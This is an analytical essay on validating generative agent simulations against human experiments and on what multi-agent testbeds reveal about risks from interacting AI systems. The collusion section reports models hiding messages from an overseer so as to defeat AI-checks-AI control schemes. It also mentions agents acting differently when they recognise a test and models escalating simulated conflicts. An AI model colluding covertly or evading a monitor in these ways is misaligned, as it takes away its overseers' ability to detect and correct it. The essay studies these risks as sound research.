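Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, simulated a similar economy in two ways, with reinforcement-learning agents in a program called the AI-Economist and with language-model agents in Concordia. In both versions, six people trade wood, stone and iron and build houses with them. Three are skilled builders, and the other three are novices, who can buy finished houses or buy building skill from the experts and build their own. A government collects taxes and spends them on the supply of materials. Dizaji compared three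 governing systems to find out which gives people the strongest reason to build houses instead of trading them. Each taxpayer decides how to spend the money in one system, all taxpayers vote on it in another, and the government decides alone in the third.

The trained agents built the most relative to how much they traded under the voting system. The Concordia agents' results were different and depended on the government's aim. They seemed to build most with the government deciding on the spending if it aimed for equality, and with each taxpayer deciding if it aimed for productivity.

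Dizaji ran each combination of settings only once and describes the work as exploratory. The results for the trained agents are ratios of building to trading, while the Concordia results are amounts of each activity. More importantly, neither simulation was compared with human results, so their disagreement does not show which is closer to people, and agreement would not have shown that either was close.

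### Punishment and gossip

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, come closest to the developers' standard. They gave Concordia agents, running on GPT-4o, the tasks people had faced in two published experiments. They started with a very simple agent and added components when it failed to behave like the human participants. An agent passed if it showed the same effect as people, in the same direction and with statistical significance. Cross also led the work on the Melting Pot agent Hypothetical Minds.

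The first experiment, which Jordan and colleagues published in 2016, is about third-party punishment, where someone pays to punish a person who treated someone else unfairly. In the first stage, a player with $10 shares none of it with another player, and an onlooker can spend $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. In the second stage, a new player, the chooser, decides how much money to send to the onlooker. The experimenter triples it, and the onlooker decides how much to send back. People sent more to onlookers who had punished, and those onlookers returned a larger share.

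The simplest agents punished every time, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. When Cross and colleagues gave each agent its own background and personality, some stopped punishing, but choosers still sent about the same amount to punishers and non-punishers. Choosers sent the two groups different amounts only after the researchers added a component that prompted agents to consider what kind of person their partner was. The table shows the average percentage of the money that players sent or returned, with the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ, in brackets.

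| | People | Agents with personas and partner component |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9 (37.4) | 50.0 (12.8) |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5 (38.2) | 41.0 (15.7) |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3 (22.5) | 55.0 (8.9) |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9 (26.0) | 45.0 (10.8) |

Both effects have the right direction. The extra trust in punishers is only about half as large as in people, 9.0 percentage points against 16.5, and the agents are far more alike than the people were. The narrow spread makes the test easier to pass. Dividing each difference by the typical standard deviation gives

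$$\frac{16.5}{37.8} \approx 0.44 \quad \text{for people and} \quad \frac{9.0}{14.3} \approx 0.63 \quad \text{for agents.}$$

The agents' smaller effect is therefore easier to detect. Researchers can also run more simulations, which lowers the difference needed for significance. With the 400 simulations in this study, a difference of about 3 points would have been significant, less than a fifth of the human difference. Passing the test shows that the agents got the direction of the effect right, but gives little evidence that they got its size right.

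The second experiment, by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), used groups of four. Each player gets 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Players get back only half a point for each point they put in, so each does best by contributing nothing. After each of the six rounds, players move to new groups. In one version they can send anonymous notes about a groupmate to that person's next partners. In another they can also vote to exclude someone from a round. People contributed most when they could both gossip and exclude, and least when they could do neither. Contributions rose over the rounds in the version with exclusion and fell in the other two.

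Cross and colleagues first reused the agents that had passed the punishment experiment, with the same components. These agents reproduced three of the six findings in the human study. Of the Concordia studies, this comes closest to testing agents on human data that had not already shaped them, although GPT-4o may have been trained on the original paper. One failure was that the agents kept contributing when they could not exclude free riders, whereas people gradually stopped.

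The researchers then added a component that prompts for the best strategy to maximise long-term earnings. With it, the agents' contributions fell in the basic game and were highest with exclusion, so the simulation reproduced five of the six findings. With gossip alone, contributions stayed level instead of falling. A component that prompts for the agent's emotions made the match worse, because agents then contributed more with gossip alone than with gossip and exclusion.

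The five matches are weaker evidence than the first three, because Cross and colleagues chose the component by comparing the results with the human data. Agents with the new component still passed the punishment experiment, which is reassuring because a component that suited only the public goods game might have upset that earlier result.

Cross and colleagues also made two new predictions. When nobody would learn of the punishment, the share of agents that punished fell from 64.8% to 48.9%. When groups could talk before each round, contributions rose by about 7% over the version with gossip and exclusion. The first is only partly new, since earlier research by Jordan and Rand had suggested that people punish even when nobody is watching. The size of the drop is new, and a laboratory could test it with human volunteers.

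### Three theories of attitude change

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) adjusted the experiments as well as the agents. They built agents from three classic theories of why people change their attitudes. Leon Festinger thought that contradictions between a person's thoughts are uncomfortable, and that people change a thought to get rid of the discomfort. Elliot Aronson restricted this to contradictions that threaten a person's view of themselves as moral or competent. Daryl Bem thought that no discomfort is necessary, because people work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour.

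Each theory becomes a chain of prompts. The Festinger agent lists its current attitudes and beliefs, checks whether they contradict its behaviour, generates three ways to resolve any contradiction and stores the most plausible one as a new thought. In one example, an agent named Priya has agreed to tell the next participant that a dull task was fun, for $5, which she thinks is too little. She resolves the conflict by deciding that $5 is reasonable for a quick favour. A fourth agent has no theory and serves as a comparison. All of them run on Gemma 2, the model family from the 2024 contest, with 50 simulations for each condition.

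Priya's task comes from a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith. People turned pegs for a long time and then received $1 or $20 to tell someone else that they had enjoyed it. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable, apparently because $1 was too little to justify the lie. Matyas and colleagues raised the payments to $5 and $200. In a 1975 experiment, participants learned that they would have to eat a worm, and most still ate it when they were later allowed to measure it instead. The table shows average enjoyment of the peg task, on a scale from −5 to 5, and the percentage who ate the worm.

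| | People | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent | No theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment after the small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment after the large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Enjoyment with no payment and no lie | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm, having expected to have to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm, with a choice from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

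All three theory-based agents enjoyed the task more after the small payment than after the large one, and were much more likely to eat the worm if they had expected to have to. Matyas and colleagues say the agent without a theory showed no attitude change in any experiment, but their figures for the peg task show that either payment made it report more enjoyment. It did not show the difference between the two payments that made the 1959 study famous.

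The match is also weaker on a second question from that study, whether the participant would like to take part in a similar experiment. People were much keener after the small payment than after the large one (1.20 against −0.25). The agents were slightly keener after the large one (0.22 against −0.14 for the Aronson agents, and 0.53 against 0.41 for the Bem agents).

The simulations needed many adjustments. Some agents treated peg-turning as meditation, so the researchers gave every agent a memory of finding it "tedious and somewhat boring". Agents also agreed to lie because they felt sorry for the stressed experimenter, which made the payment irrelevant. The researchers then repeatedly told them that $5 was little and $200 generous. In the worm experiment, agents objected on grounds of animal welfare and consent, or saw the worm as an adventure. In an experiment about rating consumer products,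 they distrusted the manufacturers until the researchers gave them a memory that they had no ethical concerns about taking part.

Matyas and colleagues kept revising the agents until they reproduced the known effects, so the match can't count as a test. They nearly wrote one result into the Festinger agent, whose prompt includes the claim that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it. They acknowledge that they have shown only that such mechanisms are sufficient to produce the patterns, and that checks with different wording are still needed.

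They regard the adjusting as useful in itself. A written theory leaves out many conditions, and building a working version reveals some of them. The 1959 result, for example, may have depended on participants who trusted the laboratory and found repetitive work dull. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but each adjustment has another possible explanation. The agents' scruples may reflect how people think today, or they may come from companies training chat models to raise ethical concerns. Researchers could test this by asking people today to turn the pegs.

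The simulations don't yet show which theory is right either, because agents built on each of the three produce the main effects. The agents do differ in detail. In the product experiment, people who chose between an attractive and an unattractive item later rated their choice slightly higher, by 0.47 points on average, while the Bem agents rated it 0.5 points lower.

### Have the models read the experiments?

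Vezhnevets and colleagues list the contamination of tests by training data as an unsolved problem. Language models are trained on many papers about the Prisoner's Dilemma, which surely affects how they play it. Many researchers think that changing the game's story while keeping the same incentives solves this. Cross and colleagues only thinly disguised their games, because they copied well-known experiments and their agents' prompts mention the type of game.

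However, the agents did not simply repeat the published results. If GPT-4o had been doing so, the agents with personas should have trusted punishers more even without the partner component, and they didn't. The Gemma 2 agent without a theory also failed to reproduce the effects that made its experiments famous. It is harder to rule out that a prompt to think about a partner's character could lead the model to draw on research on punishment and trust, and so to act as that research describes. Only an experiment that was unpublished when the model was trained avoids both problems.

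Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, disguised a standard test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, as 200 Concordia simulations, made from 40 short stories in five versions each. In one story, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" and the listener knows that the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know about the handle and know that the other knows, the speaker probably wants to find out whether the window can be opened anyway. The agent picks the listener's next action from four options.

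The agents chose the expected action in only a small share of cases. Telling them explicitly what the other person believed did not help. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that language models' earlier successes on such tests may come from memorised patterns. They refer to GPT-4 in their abstract, but their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may do much better. They also decided which answers were correct themselves and had no people take the test. Some of the stories depend on fine distinctions that people might sometimes have missed too.

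The study also found a problem that could affect other Concordia simulations. The game master had to describe how each action affected the two characters, and GPT-4o-mini then rated how well these effects fitted the story. No average rating was above 2.11 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini was rating its own work, which makes it a poor judge, but two human annotators also checked the ratings. Lombardi and Lenci traced some of the failures to the game master's event statement, which sometimes left out what a character believed, so the effects that followed no longer made sense.

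### One model, many characters

A single language model usually speaks for every character in a simulation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations in which one model had every character's information with simulations in which each character had only its own. Models did better with all the information, and struggled when the characters had different information, as people do in real life. A lifelike conversation written by one model with everyone's information is therefore weak evidence that the model can simulate two people who don't know each other's thoughts.

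Concordia avoids the simplest form of this problem because each agent has its own memory and its own calls to the model. Agents still face the harder task, and the results on false beliefs suggest that weaker models fail at it.

Giving agents separate memories does not give them distinct characters either. All of Cross and colleagues' simplest agents punished, even at a fairly high sampling temperature of 1.0. Personas made the agents differ, but the amounts that choosers sent still varied only about a third as much as among people. This lack of variation matters because a few unusual people can decide the outcome. For example, one player who never contributes may lead the rest of the group to stop, but a population of moderate agents may never include such a player.

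*Persona Generators* (2026) aims to create more varied characters for any given context, and uses Concordia to see how they answer a questionnaire. The program resets each character's memory after every question so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. A wider range of characters helps if a simulation leaves out unusual people, but researchers still need surveys to find out how common each kind of person is.

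Stereotypes are a related problem. A model may have learned more about a group from what others write about it than from its members, and Vezhnevets and colleagues expect this to be worse for minorities. The error is hard to notice because a stereotyped answer can seem plausible to a researcher from outside the group. Measuring algorithmic fidelity is meant to reveal such errors by comparing the model's answers with surveys of the group.

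Vezhnevets and colleagues also see a case for simulating people whom surveys miss. People with little trust in others often don't answer pollsters' calls or sign up for experiments, but millions of them write online, so a language model may have learned something about them that a survey would not show. However, researchers can't easily check these simulations, because they lack survey answers to compare them with.

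Some of the strongest evidence that simulated people can match real ones comes from outside Concordia. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people, built an agent from each interview and compared the agents' answers in surveys and economic games with the people's own. Cross and colleagues describe the accuracy as remarkable and suggest using the same approach to represent individual differences. An interview gives the model much more information than an age and a list of personality traits, so it should reduce the influence of stereotypes. But predicting how these people would live, trade or argue with one another is a different task, in which small errors in each agent can add up.

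### Looking for causes

Not all defenders of the method claim that it predicts what people will do. In their 2025 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish simulation from prediction. They see simulation mainly as a way to study what would happen under different conditions and why, though ideally a good simulation should also predict well.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes a similar case for a method called RePair, in which researchers calibrate a simulated world and then keep it fixed. They write each possible cause of a social pattern as a rule in plain language, compare matched runs to estimate its effect, and check the agents' behaviour for signs that the supposed cause was at work. The paper claims only that RePair helps compare mechanisms that *could* produce a pattern within a simulation.

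This more modest aim still requires some likeness to people. If Glenn's disinformation worked in Storhampton because agents running on GPT-4o-mini accept whatever they read, a defence that works there might not protect real voters. Researchers would have to show at least that the agents are about as gullible as people.

Simulations are easier to justify as a first step before a study with people. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (2025) describes Concordia characters with health conditions that talk to an AI coaching program. If the coach handles these simulated users badly, its developers have good reason to look for faults before patients use it. They still need to test it with patients even if it does well.

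This approach would also suit Cross and colleagues' discussion periods. Researchers could simulate dozens of ways to organise the discussion and test the two or three most promising with volunteers. If the simulation results were misleading, the researchers would waste a few sessions but still gain new human data for checking the agents.

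## What the tests can show about risks from interacting AI systems

Simulated voters are useful only if they resemble real ones. The gap between simulation and reality can be smaller for AI systems, because a company can test the same program it uses in a product. Scores from Melting Pot and Concordia therefore look like fairly direct evidence of how AI systems will treat one another once many are in use. How good that evidence is depends on what can go wrong between AI systems and how much of that the tests cover.

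*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although they could all gain by it. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing. Several of the report's more than 40 authors, including Joel Leibo, also worked on the testbeds or the contests.

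### Miscoordination

Agents miscoordinate in this strict sense only if they want exactly the same outcome, as two players on one team do. Two players competing for a single prize want different outcomes, so a conflict between them is not miscoordination.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an experiment on making way for emergency vehicles. They gave one GPT-3.5 model extra training on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Each specialised model had learned a sensible rule and would presumably have done well among drivers trained on the same rule.

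Melting Pot can catch this kind of failure because it tests agents with partners from outside their training group. The kitchen games and Pure Coordination are the clearest tests of it, but the developers' agents barely learned to cook, so their kitchen results are weak evidence of whether they could coordinate with an unfamiliar partner. In the Concordia contest, the pub setting comes closest to pure coordination, but it is strictly a mixed-motive game because the friends have different favourite pubs.

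Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to talk or talking takes too many resources. Neither testbed covers time pressure well, the kind two cars face when approaching a junction. A step in Melting Pot waits until every player has chosen an action, and most Concordia simulations wait for each agent's reply.

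### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues define "conflict" as any outcome of a mixed-motive game in which someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors are in conflict because both would do better by cooperating. If one player exploits the other, the outcome doesn't count as conflict, even though the exploited player gets nothing, because any other outcome would leave the exploiter worse off. An agent can therefore avoid conflict in this sense and still treat its partner very badly.

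The testbeds are probably most relevant to the risk of conflict, which most of Melting Pot and all five Concordia contest settings involve, usually as a social dilemma. Hammond and colleagues give the everyday example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They also describe GovSim, a benchmark in which language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Its developers tested 15 models, and even the most advanced sustained the shared resource only 54% of the time. GovSim is close to a text version of Commons Harvest, and its results suggest that language models of that generation had a similar problem to the selfish learners in Melting Pot.

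The testbeds cover threats less well. In another study that Hammond and colleagues cite, AI agents controlled eight simulated nations, and all five language models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start. Melting Pot's players can remove one another or destroy walls, but they cannot make verbal threats. Concordia's agents can talk, but none of the eight tags that the contest organisers used to label the required skills covers making or resisting threats.

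Some conflicts also persist however capable the agents are. Suppose a seller has a lantern that cost 5 coins, and a buyer is equally likely to value it at 10 or 20 coins. The seller can name one price. A price of 10 always leads to a sale and earns 5 coins. A price of 20 leads to a sale half of the time and earns 15 coins when it does, an average of 7.5. A seller who wants to earn as much as possible will ask for 20, and half of the time a deal that could have suited both falls through. Hammond and colleagues point out that general advances in AI may not solve such problems, because the problems come from the incentive to hide information. A poor result in a haggling scenario can therefore reflect either a lack of skill or a sensible gamble by the seller that failed.

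### Collusion

In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices automatically. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues summarise, this raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. They conclude that the programs had probably learned to keep prices high together. They also mention evidence of collusion between algorithms on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands. Economists have shown in simpler settings that pricing programs can learn to collude without exchanging messages.

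The testbeds have difficulty with collusion because its payoffs look just like those of a social dilemma. In the table below, two petrol stations play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high. The stations' payoffs are the standard ones for that game, and the customers' payoffs are invented.

| What the stations do | Station A | Station B | Customers | Stations together | Everybody |
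|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep prices high | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A undercuts B | 5 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Both keep prices low | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

High prices are the best outcome if only the stations count and the worst if customers count too. Two colluding stations would score high on Melting Pot's focal per-capita return. Adding up all players' rewards, as Trivedi and colleagues do to define social welfare, would also miss the harm to customers, because they are not players in the game.

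Neither testbed's main score counts cooperation among the tested agents as a harm, though both have settings in which it could be one. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, the leading agents raised their scores by cooperating with their own side and removing outsiders. In Concordia's strike scenario, workers jointly withhold their labour to raise its price, at the boss's expense. Most people see an important difference between a strike and a cartel, but it depends on judgements about bargaining power and fairness that the payoffs don't include. A high score in the strike scenario is evidence that agents can hold a group together against a third party, but whether that is welcome depends on who the third party is.

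Smith and colleagues want agents whose cooperation resists uncooperative strategies, remains stable and changes only when the agents find a better way to cooperate. A successful cartel also has these properties, since it survives price-cutters, lasts for years and raises its price when the market allows.

Collusion can also be a direct safety problem. In several proposals for controlling advanced AI, one system checks the work of another, which fails if the two collude. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model hid a message for another in ordinary text while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Melting Pot's agents don't use language, so they can't be tested for this. Concordia stores everything its agents write, so a researcher could search a simulation for hidden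 messages, but the contest's scores and rankings didn't include such a check. Researchers have started building separate tools to detect collusion, such as *Colosseum* (2026), an audit for groups of AI agents that are supposed to cooperate.

### From a score to a prediction

Suppose a company tests its purchasing agent in one of the testbeds, gets a good score and concludes that the agent will get along with other companies' agents. This conclusion needs four premises:

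1. The scenarios resemble the situations that the agent will face.
2. The bots resemble its future co-players.
3. The tested agent resembles the one that the company deploys.
4. The score goes down when the agent causes harm.

The evidence for the first premise is weak even within the testbeds. The top teams in the Melting Pot contest did very well in some games and very badly in others. A good score in Clean Up doesn't guarantee a good score in Allelopathic Harvest, and it is even weaker evidence about agents that share an electricity grid. Several Concordia entrants' agents scored lower in the final evaluation, although the five settings stayed the same.

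The best defence of these scenarios is that they only need to share their incentives with real situations. A clean river and a flu vaccine, for example, both create a free-rider problem. This is a fair reason to study simple games, but incentives alone don't determine how agents behave, as Leibo and colleagues showed with two games in 2017.

The bots are a mixed case. Their designers chose types that matter in real life, such as free riders, and players who retaliate or who cooperate only if others do. But the right partner can be hard to think of in advance. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook. Suppose one bot always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 30% more. Each round multiplies the price by

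$$0.99 \times 1.30 = 1.287,$$

so a $50 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds. Either bot would have looked reasonable in a test against a seller with a steady price. These percentages are invented, but they show how two harmless rules can combine into an absurd one. A background population helps only if it contains a partner that triggers the problem.

Melting Pot can test how an agent behaves towards copies of itself. This is useful because many AI agents run on a small number of underlying models, so an agent may often meet another very like itself. Some decision theorists argue that this changes what an agent should do. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a near-copy might reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so cooperating would lead to 3 points and defecting to 1. Tests with several copies of the same focal agent can show whether agents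 act this way, but the tests of the language-model agent Hypothetical Minds used only one focal agent.

The third premise holds for hardly any published result. Most Melting Pot results come from small trained networks or hand-written rules, and the Concordia contest used Gemma 2, which is far behind the models that companies deploy in 2026. The contest's agents also played human characters, whereas a purchasing agent works for somebody and may have to choose between a good deal for its user and a fair one for the seller.

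This is a weakness of the experiments, not the software. Both testbeds accept new agents, so a company could run its actual product in Concordia. It would have to write some code to connect the two, and the agent might behave differently without its usual tools or if it recognised the scenario as a test. Still, this premise would be the easiest of the four to repair.

The score is the premise that worries me least in theory and most in practice. -->
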